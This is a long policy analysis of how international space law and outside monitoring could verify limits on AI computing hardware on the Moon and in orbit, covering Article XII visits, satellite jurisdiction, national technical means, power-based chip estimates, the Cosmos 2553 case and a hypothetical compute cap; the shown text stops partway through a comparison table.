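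Neither base would have enough electricity for a large data centre. In 2025 NASA called for a lunar reactor of at least 100 kilowatts by 2030, and China and Russia agreed to build a lunar power station by the mid-2030s. A base that devoted an entire 100 kilowatts to computing could run only around a hundred H100s. On these plans, a verifier could set a low upper limit on lunar computing from the power supply alone. A visit would be most useful for confirming that no second reactor had been secretly added.

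Distance also limits the uses of computing on the Moon. A signal takes about 1.3 seconds each way, which is acceptable for backups or for training a model but slow for a chatbot. The computers at a first base will probably handle its own navigation, life support and science. An agreement would have to distinguish these computers from a data centre that serves customers on Earth, which could be difficult because the hardware might be identical.

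### Safety zones

The Artemis Accords are political commitments on exploring the Moon that the United States and seven other countries signed in October 2020. More than sixty countries have now joined, but China and Russia have not. The Accords aren't a treaty and can't change Article XII, but they introduce safety zones, a practice that would affect any visit.

A safety zone is the area around an operation in which another party's activity could cause harmful interference. The state running the operation sets the zone's size on scientific and engineering grounds, and is supposed to shrink or end the zone as the work changes. It tells other states about the zone and coordinates with them. The Accords set no maximum radius. For comparison, NASA's 2011 guidelines for protecting the Apollo sites asked visiting spacecraft to land at least two kilometres away.

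Critics, including Russian and Chinese commentators, see these zones as a way to claim territory, which Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids. The signatories answer that a zone requests coordination and does not bar entry. The Accords also commit them to respect free access to all areas and the rest of the treaty, including Article XII. A host could still draw a large zone around a data centre, cite dust and radio interference, and keep a visitor in consultations for a long time. It could already make most of those arguments under the treaty, but a published zone would make them look more official.

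Safety zones may help verification more than they hinder it. A state that announces one has to disclose where the operation is and roughly what it involves, and under the Artemis Accords it is expected to explain the boundaries if another signatory asks. That would be more precise than anything the Registration Convention requires, and visitors would know where to go. An oversized zone around a supposedly small experiment would also be a reason to ask questions. China has made no such commitment for its own base, so anyone who wanted to visit a computer there would have to start from whatever China chose to report under Article XI.

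## Why the right to visit does not reach satellites

The right to visit is hard to use on the Moon. In orbit, where companies plan to put nearly all their computers, it doesn't exist. The legal argument runs as follows:

1. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens a facility to visitors only if it is "on the Moon and other celestial bodies".
2. Under Article VIII, the State of registry keeps jurisdiction and control over its satellite, so other states need its consent to interfere with it.
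3. No other article gives foreign states access to a satellite.

Some lawyers read parts of the treaty more broadly, mostly to deal with debris, but their readings would not allow an inspector inside a working satellite.

### Only on a celestial body

Most of the rules in the *Outer Space Treaty* (1967) apply to "outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies", which includes every orbit. Article XII, which grants the right to visit, leaves out the words "outer space" and covers only the Moon and other celestial bodies. The drafters could have included orbit if they had wanted to, as they did in Article IV, where the ban on nuclear weapons extends to orbit around the Earth but the ban on military bases and weapons tests applies only on celestial bodies.

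The negotiators had a chance to extend visits to orbit. The American draft covered only celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space. After the United States accepted the wider scope in 1966, India suggested adding outer space to the article on visits, because it expected states to build platforms there. Dembling and Arons mention the suggestion only in a footnote, and had the impression that other delegations didn't take it seriously. A likely reason is that a right to visit orbiting objects would have covered the superpowers' reconnaissance satellites.

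Legal experts still confine the right to celestial bodies. The Woomera Manual, an unofficial restatement of the law on military space activities, has a rule called "Visits to Facilities on the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies", according to the contents list published by the bookseller Wildy.

Dembling and Arons describe Article I as giving free access to all areas of outer space, although the text promises free access only to areas of celestial bodies. Even under their broader reading, a state could fly through the space around a satellite but would have no right to open it.

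### What jurisdiction and control means

In *Application of the Hard Law Pillar to Space Debris and ADR*, part of a Leiden thesis on active debris removal (ADR), Tian (2024) interprets Article VIII as giving the State of registry both a power to regulate and a right to forbid other states to manipulate, capture or move its satellite. On this reading, the State keeps that right after the satellite stops working, and even after it breaks into pieces.

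However, Article VIII also applies to bases on the Moon, where Article XII allows visits. Jurisdiction therefore doesn't rule out visits by itself. A foreign state needs either the owner's consent or a rule that grants access, and no such rule exists for orbit.

Lawyers have argued about this mainly over dead satellites. Chatterjee (2014), in *Legal Issues Relating to Unauthorised Space Debris Remediation*, uses the case of Envisat, a European satellite that lost contact with the ground in April 2012 and has drifted since, to argue that nobody may intercept a space object without the prior consent of its State of registry. China and the Group of 77 developing countries took the same position on removal in a joint statement to the COPUOS Legal Subcommittee in 2021. If a state needs that consent even to remove a dead satellite, it is hard to see how it could lawfully open a working one without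 it.

Long and Huang (2023), in *Responsibilities and Legal Concerns in the Governance of Active Space Debris Removal*, are more permissive, arguing that states have a right to remove identifiable foreign debris if it threatens them or if they have the technology to do so. But the remover owes strict duties to the registering state unless UN authorisation, an agreement transferring jurisdiction, or an emergency justifies the removal. This right wouldn't cover a working data centre that keeps to its orbit, because it isn't debris and doesn't threaten to hit anyone.

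International law sometimes excuses a breach on grounds of distress, when the act is the only reasonable way to save lives. Tian's example is the film *Gravity*, in which an American astronaut escapes in a Chinese spacecraft. Distress would hardly apply to a computer with nobody near it.

Necessity is a more promising argument for a state that wants to inspect a satellite. The International Court of Justice set out the conditions in 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. A state that pleads necessity must be protecting an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, by the only means available. Its action must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state, and it must not have helped to cause the danger.

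A government that feared a foreign satellite was training a dangerous AI model might persuade a court that an essential interest was at stake. But it would need evidence establishing the danger before it acted, and it would want to inspect the satellite to get that evidence. The other government could also object that the satellite holds sensitive data, an argument Tian considers possible even for a dead satellite.

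### Borderline cases

Article XII doesn't apply to a station in lunar orbit, because the station is not "on" the Moon. It would therefore give no right to visit the computer that Starcloud plans to send to lunar orbit in 2028, though it would if the same computer were on the surface. The Moon Agreement also covers lunar orbit and would allow visits in both places, but it doesn't bind the United States, Russia or China.

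**A facility anchored to a small asteroid** is probably open to visitors. The treaty doesn't define "celestial body" or set a minimum size, and an asteroid is one in the ordinary sense. But the right to visit covers only facilities "on" a celestial body, so the operator might avoid a visit by releasing the anchors, pushing off gently and waiting a short distance away until the visitors had gone. The speed needed to escape from a round asteroid is R√(8πGρ/3), where R is its radius, ρ its density and G the gravitational constant (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹). For a rock 100 metres across with twice the density of water, that is about 5 centimetres per second. The visitors could argue that a facility still using the asteroid remains "on" it, but the treaty doesn't settle the question.

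**A machine that lands and lifts off again** is open to visitors only while on the surface. Preparing a visit would take months, so a computer that stayed for two weeks could leave before anyone arrived. Taking off just to avoid a visit would arguably breach the duty to carry out a treaty in good faith, but the operator could say it had always planned to leave.

A Lagrange point is a place in empty space where a craft can hold its position relative to two bodies such as the Sun and the Earth. A platform there isn't on a celestial body, so Article XII doesn't apply to it. One such point, about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth towards the Sun, has almost unbroken sunlight. A signal takes five seconds to get there, which would matter little for training a model. A large computer there would be much farther away than the Moon, and other states would have no more right to visit it than a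 satellite in low orbit.

**An object no state has registered** is still not open to boarding by any state, Tian argues, because under Article VIII the State of registry "retains" jurisdiction, which implies that registration didn't create it. Other links, such as who launched and owns the object, then help determine which state has authority. If jurisdiction did depend on registration, the Starlink satellites from May 2025 would have been open to boarding for the five months the United States took to report them, and nobody thinks they were.

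Under the law of the sea, a warship may stop and board a ship on the high seas if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship has no nationality. The space treaties contain no similar right over an unregistered satellite. A missing registry entry would only make it harder to work out which government to ask for consent.

### Consultation and observation

The treaty does offer two procedures in orbit, under Articles IX and X. Neither involves an inspection.

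Under Article IX, a state that has reason to believe its planned activity could cause harmful interference with other states' peaceful activities in space must consult them first. A state worried about another's plans may also request consultation. Consultation could help if a large constellation threatened to crowd out other satellites or jam their signals. But the article covers only interference with activities in space, and training an AI model on one satellite doesn't interfere with others. A government worried about what the model might do on Earth would struggle to base a complaint on Article IX.

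Even a valid request leads only to a discussion. The article doesn't require the other state to hand over documents or open its satellite, and it doesn't involve a neutral third party. In 1966, Japan proposed that states report potentially harmful experiments to the UN Secretary-General beforehand. The Soviet delegate rejected the proposal, partly because he didn't want the Secretary-General to have any role in applying the treaty.

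Article IX may restrict the inspector more than the satellite's owner. A state must consult before flying close to a foreign satellite if it has reason to think this could interfere with the satellite, so the owner would know about the inspection in advance.

Article X is about following one's own spacecraft from another country's territory. It deals with requests for "an opportunity to observe the flight of space objects launched by those States", and "those States" most naturally means the states making the request.

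The negotiating history supports this reading, because Article X grew out of the Soviet demand that countries hosting American tracking stations host Soviet ones too. The Americans, backed by twelve other delegations, objected that this would penalise cooperation, since a country that hosted no foreign stations would have no such obligation. A later Soviet version offered to reimburse the host's expenses, but this didn't settle the dispute.

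The final text of Article X requires governments only to consider requests "on a basis of equality", and leaves the conditions to agreement between the states concerned. China could use it to ask Chile for a tracking site, and Chile could decline. If Chile agreed, China might well be able to follow American satellites from the site, but it would learn only how they moved and not what their processors were doing.

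The remaining articles do not provide a right to inspect satellites either. President Eisenhower proposed in 1960 that the UN verify all spacecraft launches, which might have let inspectors see a satellite before it left the ground, but the treaty contains no such provision. A state may find another state's satellite on its own territory after a crash, but Article VIII requires it to return the satellite.

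### Looking, approaching and touching

A state may lawfully observe a foreign satellite from a distance without consent. Outer space is free for all states to use, and no state owns the space around its satellites. A telescope or an ordinary tracking radar doesn't interfere with the satellite it observes, though a powerful laser could if it dazzled the satellite's sensors.

The legality of approaching a satellite is harder to judge. Engineers call this a rendezvous and proximity operation, which the American research institute IDA defines as two space objects deliberately manoeuvring close together for a purpose such as inspection or docking. The treaty sets no minimum distance, but an approach can still be unlawful, so Global Security Review goes too far when it argues that the law cannot limit how close the objects come.

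Article IX requires states, including their armed forces, to act with "due regard to the corresponding interests" of others. McGill University's *McGill Manual* (2022), another unofficial restatement of space law, was written by a group of experts that included Russians, Chinese and Americans. The group agreed that states must not interfere with one another's space activities and that military operations have no general exemption, according to Breaking Defense's *New legal manual on peacetime military space activities could aid norms drive* (2022).

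The treaty doesn't define due regard, so what it requires of an approaching craft depends on the circumstances. At the least, the craft should follow a path on which an engine failure wouldn't cause a collision. If the craft is 100 metres away and drifting towards the satellite at 10 centimetres per second, the satellite's operator has about 17 minutes to react, so the approaching state should normally warn the operator in advance and stay reachable. An orbital data centre would need extra care, because an inspecting craft that shaded its solar panels would cut its power, and exhaust from the craft's thrusters could dirty its radiators.

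Reesman and Rogers, in *In Your Space*, suggest that the United States could lead by setting criteria for "keep-out" zones and procedures for notifying operators when something goes wrong. Their model is the International Space Station, whose developers set detailed requirements for visiting spacecraft. A station's operators can refuse to let a craft dock if it doesn't meet their requirements. Imposing a zone on a rival that only wants to fly past is much harder, because no state can claim part of an orbit as its territory.

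If an inspecting spacecraft hit a satellite, the spacecraft's launching state would be liable only if that state, or someone it was responsible for, was at fault. Tian notes that the Liability Convention doesn't define fault and that no state has brought a claim under it for damage in space. The risk of a hostile reaction is probably a bigger deterrent than liability. A speaker quoted in Georgetown Law's *Security in Outer Space* (2025) warned that other states could see close approaches and satellite servicing as threatening.

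Touching a foreign satellite, whether by docking with it, moving it, opening a panel or plugging in a cable, requires the consent of its State of registry. That consent has limits, so permission to refuel a satellite doesn't include permission to copy the data it stores. Tian (2024), in *Legal aspects of Active Debris Removal (ADR)*, warns that the State of registry may see an attempt to bypass its consent as hostile, even when the target is debris.

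A state could also get into a satellite's computer by radio, without going near it. The McGill Manual has a rule on cyber activities that count as space activities, so the subject falls within space law. Breaking into the computer to read its logs would probably be unlawful because, like opening a panel, it would interfere with a system under another state's control. Receiving a signal that the satellite transmits is more like looking at the satellite.

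### The "legal vacuum"

Computers in orbit are still under the jurisdiction of the State that registered the satellite, and Article VI makes "the appropriate State Party" supervise each company in space. Vishal Sharma's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (JURIST, 2026) argues that these computers could become "Legal Ghost Ships" beyond the reach of any democratic audit or subpoena, which is wrong about the State responsible for them. Sharma objects that a court on Earth can't seize an orbital server, but an American court can order SpaceX to produce records or switch off a satellite, because the company and its staff are on the ground.

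In 1967, Dembling and Arons wrote that Article VI would rule out purely private, unregulated activity in space even when private activity became commonplace, and that it seemed to require at least some licensing and enforcement. However, the treaty doesn't define the "appropriate" state that must supervise a company. Sharma takes it to be the launching State, but if a company's own country had no part in the launch, the two governments could each expect the other to supervise.

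Cross-border projects may come under too many laws at once. Lupi and de Sá e Frade (2026) write in *In orbit* that orbital data centres are "not in a regulatory vacuum" and that operators should expect overlapping claims of authority. For example, EU privacy law may apply to a satellite registered outside the European Union if it processes Europeans' personal data. A draft EU law would go further and allow the main providers of data from space to supply it in the EU only if it came from satellites in the EU's register. The draft could change, but it shows how a government that can't board a satellite might still pressure its operator by controlling access to customers.

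LaRivee and Petit make a narrower and better argument in *In space, everyone can hear you stream* (2026). They accept that governments are responsible for the satellites they or their companies launch, but point out that the data isn't launched, and conclude that no legal framework covers its ownership, use or movement. They are right that the space treaties deal with objects and activities in general and contain no specific rules for data, but their conclusion goes too far, since they mention EU privacy law themselves.

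Sharma is also right that a regulator can't board an orbital server, and a foreign regulator usually can't give orders to its operator either. If the United States suspected a Chinese satellite of running a forbidden training job, China's government would have the clearest legal power to demand the satellite's logs.

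## National technical means: monitoring from outside

A government can use its own sensors to watch a foreign satellite it can't board. These sensors are called national technical means of verification. The term dates from 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear missiles and missile defences. The Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory, so each side relied on its own satellites, radars and listening posts.

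### What the 1972 clause requires

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited systems for shooting down missiles. Under its Article XII, each party was to use its own technical means to check compliance, "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". Michael Krepon, an arms-control analyst, reproduces the article in an essay from about 2010.

Each party also accepts two duties that make this monitoring possible. It must not interfere with the other's sensors, so it may not blind, jam or shoot down a satellite that photographs missile sites. It must also avoid "deliberate concealment measures" that impede those sensors, such as building a roof over a silo to hide it.

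The duty not to conceal doesn't require either party to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". A factory that had always built missiles indoors could keep doing so. If an agreement on computing copied this wording, an operator couldn't wrap a satellite in a shroud to hide its radiators, but wouldn't have to make the chips visible, since satellite makers have always put electronics inside closed boxes.

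Encryption would be harder to deal with. A later treaty, START I, largely barred the two sides from encrypting the measurements their missiles radioed back during test flights. Operators of orbital data centres could hardly accept a general ban on encryption, because their customers need it to protect their data. An agreement might instead require operators to leave the satellites' power and temperature readings unencrypted.

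The treaties never define national technical means. Gleason and Riesbeck (2020), in a paper for the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit adviser to the US government, explain that both governments preferred to leave the term undefined. A list would have exposed secret sensors, shown a potential cheat what to avoid, and needed updating with every new technology. The vagueness also widened the protection, because neither side could be sure which satellites counted. In practice, the ban covered all of the other side's military and intelligence satellites. Even GPS satellites may qualify, since they carry detectors for nuclear explosions.

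### What survived New START

The clause reappeared, with small changes, in most of the nuclear treaties that followed:

| Agreement | Signed | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | Expired in 1977 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1974 | Apparently still in force |
| SALT II | 1979 | Never ratified |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1987 | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
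| Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty | 1990 | Russia suspended it in 2007 and left in 2023 |
| START I | 1991 | Expired in 2009 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1996 | Never entered into force |
| New START | 2010 | Expired in February 2026 |

New START, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later, Russian officials said they would keep to its central limits on weapon numbers as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). The same report mentions a promise not to interfere with monitoring only as something the two governments might agree on in future, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026) lists it among the priorities for new talks.

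Those talks have barely begun. On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting weapons or managing the risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

One binding ban on interference seems to have survived in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons and which Krepon calls "long-forgotten". The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990 and renews every five years unless a party gives six months' notice, according to the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. The U.S. State Department (2025) still treated it as binding on Russia in April 2025. If neither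 government gave notice by that June, it now runs until December 2030. Gleason and Riesbeck overlook this treaty when they describe New START as the only legally binding ban of this kind between the two countries.

The surviving ban protects only sensors that check compliance with the limit on nuclear tests, and it doesn't prohibit concealment. It probably covers a satellite that photographs Russia's test site, even if the satellite also photographs other things, but probably not a radar that tracks satellites. The treaty binds only the United States and Russia. China has more computing hardware in orbit than either country. It has signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, but no agreement in the table binds it.

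### Are monitoring satellites protected anyway?

None of the UN space treaties contains a clause on national technical means. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* (2024) lists the treaty's bans on nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon, but no protection for the sensors that would detect a breach.

Such a clause would have been hard to negotiate in 1966. In 1962 the Soviet Union had proposed declaring that using satellites to gather intelligence on other countries was incompatible with humanity's aims in space. The United States kept its reconnaissance satellites officially secret until 1978. Gleason and Riesbeck find that the Soviet Union came to accept such satellites for checking treaties, but perhaps never for general spying. In 1979 a Soviet legal scholar still argued that it was unlawful to use a satellite to gather more information than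 the treaties required. An agreement on computing that named national technical means would therefore give the monitoring a stronger legal basis.

Without one, a monitoring satellite has the same protection as any other satellite. Destroying it would normally be a use of force, which the UN Charter forbids except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The main rule on milder interference is the Outer Space Treaty's duty of "due regard". Gleason and Riesbeck report that many scholars think deliberate interference would breach this duty. But brief interference, such as dazzling a satellite's camera for thirty seconds, may be hard for the owner to prove.

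Fear of escalation may protect some satellites better than the law does. CFR points out that if an early-warning satellite is blinded, analysts could suspect that an attack is under way. A state would have less to fear from blinding a satellite that only photographs data centres.

But the lost clause matters less for watching satellites than for watching missile silos. A state needs satellites to see a silo deep inside Russia, but it can track most objects in low orbit with radars and telescopes on its own soil, which nobody can attack without attacking the country itself.

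### What a satellite reveals from outside

A satellite's **orbit** is the easiest thing to measure. A radar times its echo to find the satellite's distance and uses the shift in the echo's frequency to find its speed. Measurements from a few passes are enough to calculate the orbit, including the details that a UN registration leaves out.

Trackers estimate a satellite's **size** from the strength of its radar echo, the amount of sunlight it reflects and, with the best radars, a rough image of its shape. In low orbits, they can also measure how quickly the thin upper atmosphere slows the satellite. Drag slows a large, light object more than a small, heavy one, so an analyst who knows the satellite's size can estimate its mass.

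**Manoeuvres** show up as changes in a satellite's orbit, but the reason for them is often unclear. ESA warns that dodging a collision can look much like correcting the satellite's route over the ground. Emptying the fuel tanks at the end of a mission can also look like an ordinary manoeuvre. In its annual report, ESA accepts these limits rather than "risk over-interpreting the available data", which would be a good rule for treaty verifiers as well.

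**Radio emissions** show that a satellite is operating, which frequencies it uses and roughly when it sends data. Encryption hides the content. Laser links hide much more, because a narrow beam between two satellites may never reach a listener. A radio listener could therefore miss nearly all of Starmind's traffic.

Heat is the most promising clue to computing, but it is easy to misread. In steady sunlight, a satellite gives off about the same total heat whether its chips are busy or idle. When the chips are busy, they turn electricity from the solar panels into heat, which the radiators shed. When they are idle, that energy stays in the panels and heats them instead. A panel that absorbs 90% of the sunlight and converts 30% of it to electricity would run at very roughly 30°C with the chips on and 60°C with them off.

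An observer therefore has to see the radiators separately from the panels. At a distance of 100 kilometres, a thermal camera with a half-metre mirror could distinguish details about 2.4 metres apart. That would be enough to tell them apart on a Starmind satellite 70 metres across, but not on one as small as Starcloud-1.

Warm radiators would show that the equipment was drawing power, but not what it was doing. An operator could also run pointless calculations constantly to keep the temperature steady.

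### How many chips the solar panels can power

The most useful measurement for a limit on computing is probably the area of a satellite's solar panels, because chips can't run without power. Sunlight near the Earth carries about 1,361 watts per square metre. With 100 square metres of panel at 30% efficiency, a satellite would generate:

1,361 × 100 × 0.30 ≈ 40,800 watts, or about 41 kilowatts

An Nvidia H100 draws up to 700 watts. Memory, networking and cooling bring the total to around one kilowatt per chip, so the satellite could run roughly 40.

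This figure is an upper limit, because panels age, they don't always face the Sun, and the rest of the satellite needs power too. Batteries would allow a short burst above 41 kilowatts, but over a whole orbit the satellite can't use more energy than it collects. The calculation wouldn't hold for a satellite with a nuclear reactor. The Soviet Union flew reactors on radar satellites until 1988, so an analyst would need some reason to rule one out.

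The number of chips also gives a minimum time for training a model. Suppose each H100 has a peak speed of 1 quadrillion operations per second and averages 40% of that during training. A satellite with 40 of them would perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. One satellite would need almost 20 years to reach that threshold. About 240 could reach it in a month if their links were fast enough for them to work as one machine.

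So an observer could conclude, without the owner's help, that one satellite of this size had not trained such a model by itself. This conclusion would weaken as chips improved. With chips that did five times as much work per watt, the same satellite would need four years, and 48 satellites would need a month. The panels would look the same with either kind of chip, so the observer would also have to know which chips were on board.

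The area of a satellite's solar panels doesn't show what the power is for. A current Starlink satellite has roughly 100 square metres of panel and uses it mainly for broadband. Radar satellites and electric thrusters also need a lot of power. Large panels and radiators with few antennas would suggest computing, but an observer couldn't tell from them whether the computers were training AI models, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather.

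The method is weakest for small computers. One H100 needs only about 2.5 square metres of panel, which many ordinary satellites could spare. This matters little if an agreement limits only very large training runs, but panel area would be almost no help in enforcing a ban on any undeclared AI chip in orbit.

### Objects that trackers can't identify

These measurements are useful only if the analyst knows which satellite they belong to. On a shared launch, one rocket may release dozens of small satellites in quick succession. Radars first detect a cluster of similar objects, and trackers have to match each one to a name as they drift apart, often with help from the owners. According to ESA data, identifying payloads from shared launches often takes months. An American launch in December 2018 released 64 satellites, and trackers were still trying to identify some of them the following year.

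During that time, an analyst might know where every object was but not which one carried the computer. An owner could prolong the confusion by not helping to identify it. Large satellites are easier to pick out, so the delay would be a bigger problem when monitoring a small experiment than when monitoring Starmind.

Some objects are never identified. ESA has a category for objects that nobody can trace to a launch, and its report leaves out others that move too unpredictably for trackers to match one sighting with the next. Most of these objects are probably debris.

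The public catalogues also have deliberate gaps. The US military publishes orbits for most of what it tracks but withholds those of its own secret satellites. ESA supplements the American data with a Russian catalogue, and hobbyists with cameras and binoculars find many of the missing satellites. China and Russia have their own radars and presumably track these satellites too. The gaps would matter more to a small country that wanted to check on the United States but relied on American data.

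The workload is also growing. Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite and Debris Population* (2026) lists 34,946 catalogued objects in orbit on 26 October 2026, including 17,098 working satellites. Nearly 15,000 of those satellites can manoeuvre, so trackers must keep updating their orbits. A complete Starmind constellation would multiply the number of working satellites by almost 60. Tracking so many would be much easier with SpaceX's position data, but then the verifier would rely partly on the company under inspection.

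### Photographing satellites from orbit

Cameras in space can get much closer to a satellite than those on the ground. The US Space Force has inspection satellites under its Geosynchronous Space Situational Awareness Program (GSSAP), and the first pair launched in 2014. They patrol near the belt about 36,000 kilometres up where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation. Drifting slightly above or below the belt lets them pass other countries' satellites, and they can stop for a closer look. This is generally lawful if the operator takes enough care.

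Countries can detect inspection satellites approaching their own satellites. In early 2022, a US GSSAP surveillance satellite approached two Chinese satellites, which moved away in opposite directions. One of them ended up well placed to photograph the US satellite.

GSSAP operates far above the planned data centres, most of which would orbit between about 500 and 1,000 kilometres. Satellites there travel at around 7.6 kilometres per second in orbits that cross at many angles. To turn its orbit by just 10 degrees, an inspector would have to change its velocity by about 1.3 kilometres per second, more than many satellites can manage in their lifetimes. But many data centres are due to follow the line between day and night, where their orbits would be closely aligned, so one inspector in a similar orbit could drift past many of them using little fuel.

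A satellite can photograph another in passing without matching its orbit. On 17 December 2025 a Starlink satellite malfunctioned, vented propellant and shed some debris. About a day later WorldView-3, an Earth-imaging satellite owned by the American company Vantor, photographed it from 241 kilometres away. The image had a resolution of about 12 centimetres and showed that the Starlink satellite was largely intact.

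At that resolution, an analyst could measure the panels and radiators of a large data centre and count its bigger antennas. The chips would be hidden inside a closed case, and even an exposed H100 card, which is about 27 centimetres long, would cover only two or three pixels.

Commercial images are valuable to a verifier because their owner can publish them, whereas GSSAP's images are secret. They are also available to countries that have no inspection satellites. But a company is still subject to its own government's control. In March 2025 the US government temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images it had been supplying through one of its programmes. A state that bought images of American data centres from an American company would risk a similar cutoff.

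### Cosmos 2553

Russia's Cosmos 2553, launched in February 2022, is a good test of monitoring from outside because several countries and companies have watched it closely and its purpose is still disputed. Russia registers military satellites with a stock phrase that would fit this one whatever it carried.

Cosmos 2553 attracted attention because of its orbit. It circles at about 2,000 kilometres, where the only other known satellites were ten dead American ones and one dead Russian one (Breaking Defense, 2024). Russia said the satellite was testing electronics under high radiation. In May 2024, Mallory Stewart, then a senior State Department official, said that radiation there was higher than in normal low orbits (quoted in The Independent). But the US government considers the radiation too low for the endurance tests Russia described, according to SWP (2025), a German research institute.

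The United States suspects that Cosmos 2553 is a test-bed for a future nuclear weapon that would destroy other satellites. Analysts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought its orbit would also suit an Earth-observing radar satellite. The orbit is well measured, but it is consistent with an electronics test, a radar mission or a weapons programme.

The accusation became public in February 2024, after the chairman of the House intelligence committee asked President Biden to declassify information about a threat. The disclosure that followed was only partial, and a month later *Russia Working on New Space-Based Anti-Satellite Capabilities* (2024), from the Polish research institute PISM, noted that it was still unclear whether the system would have a nuclear warhead or just nuclear propulsion. President Putin denied the accusation, saying that Russia opposed putting nuclear weapons in space.

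On 24 April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained, and Russia vetoed the resolution, arguing that it should have covered every kind of weapon in space. MDWiki's *Kosmos 2553* also records the veto. The veto isn't evidence of what the satellite contains, though it looks bad for a government that says it has nothing to hide. The resolution would not have given anyone a right to inspect the satellite.

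SWP reports a consensus that Cosmos 2553 is not a live weapon. It also reports American media claims, based on government sources, that the satellite carries a dummy warhead. If so, Russia may not have broken the treaty, because it bans nuclear weapons and a dummy isn't one. Measuring a satellite's orbit cannot show whether a warhead on board is real or a dummy.

Outside monitoring revealed more about the satellite's condition. Gulf Times' *Russia satellite linked to N-weapon programme appears out of control* (2025) reports that data from two companies pointed to uncontrolled spinning. LeoLabs detected it from shifts in the frequency of its radar echoes, and Slingshot Aerospace used telescopes. LeoLabs had "high confidence" in its assessment by December 2024, according to NV's *Secret Russian satellite for nuclear arms likely defunct* (2025). The Center for Strategic and International Studies,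 an American think tank, concluded that the satellite was probably no longer working. That may have been premature, because Slingshot's later observations suggested that the satellite had stabilised.

The public could therefore learn from radar and telescopes where Cosmos 2553 was and that it had been spinning, but not what it was for. An orbital data centre would be harder to verify in one respect. A detector might pick up the uranium or plutonium in a real warhead from very close range, but a chip running a forbidden training job has no such signature.

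### Evidence from secret sources

The American case against Cosmos 2553 rests largely on unpublished intelligence. SWP writes that American agencies have been watching Russia's nuclear anti-satellite programme for almost a decade. Publishing the evidence could expose an informant or show Russia which of its communications the United States can read. Without that evidence, other governments have to decide how far to trust the United States.

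Many governments have reason to be careful. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq was hiding banned weapons, citing intercepted conversations, satellite photographs and informants' accounts. Inspectors never found the stockpiles he described. That helps explain why many governments want to see evidence for themselves, though it doesn't make the claims about Russia false.

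The State Department's April 2025 report on arms-control compliance has the same weakness. It cites earlier American findings that Russia carried out nuclear tests without the notice the Threshold Test Ban Treaty requires. The public version of that section contains no measurements and refers readers to previous reports and to information that may be available "at a higher classification".

Even when both sides accept what happened, they may disagree about what it meant. *Russia Tests ASAT Weapon, U.S. Says* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that in July 2020 the US Space Command accused Russia of testing an anti-satellite weapon after the satellite Cosmos 2543 released an object at high speed. Russia denied that this was a weapons test, and talks in Vienna later that month were inconclusive.

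A dispute about AI would probably depend even more on secret evidence. A government might photograph a foreign data centre, calculate that it had enough power for 4,000 chips and publish its full calculation. To show that the chips had trained a forbidden model, it would need evidence such as an intercepted message, a stolen log or a source inside the company. It could rarely publish such evidence, and if it did, the accused government could call it fabricated.

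The old arms-control treaties dealt with part of this problem by giving the parties a private forum. The ABM Treaty had a Standing Consultative Commission and New START had a similar body, where one side could question the other's conduct and reveal only as much evidence as it chose. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side in the New START negotiations, told CFR the commission was "all-important". The space treaties have no equivalent. Private talks also do little for other countries, which can't see the evidence and may not hear the answer.

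Sensors that many states share can provide an independent check. The organisation set up to monitor the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions and gives its members the data, even though the treaty isn't in force. In February 2026 the organisation could not confirm an American allegation that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). A very small test might escape detection, so this doesn't prove China's innocence, but it gave other governments information that didn't come from either side. An international agency with its own radars and telescopes, which some states have proposed, could similarly check claims about a computing satellite's position and size, but it would have much more trouble confirming claims about what the chips were running.

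## Following a declared and an undeclared computing facility through the rules

Suppose states agreed to cap computing in space at the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips per party. Each party would have to declare every satellite that carries more than ten, stating the capacity, the operator, and whether the chips train AI models or run finished ones. No such agreement exists, and the numbers are illustrative. The agreement would provide no inspectors, so a verifier would have only the disclosures that states already make and what sensors can detect from outside.

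Three facilities would test it in different ways:

- **The declared constellation** has 200 satellites with 30 H100s each, or 6,000 in total. Its operator has a licence, and its government has registered every satellite and declared the chips.
- **The communications satellite** carries broadband equipment and 20 H100s. Its government has registered it as a communications craft and declared no computing.
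- **The unregistered satellite** carries 30 H100s. No state has registered it or declared it.

All of these satellites have 100 square metres of solar panel, about as much as a Starlink satellite. An observer measuring the panels would therefore calculate the same upper limit for each one, about 40 H100s. Combining every existing source, a verifier could establish roughly this much:

| | Declared constellation | Communications satellite | Unregistered satellite |
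|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Yes | The satellite, but not the computers | Yes, as a tracked object |
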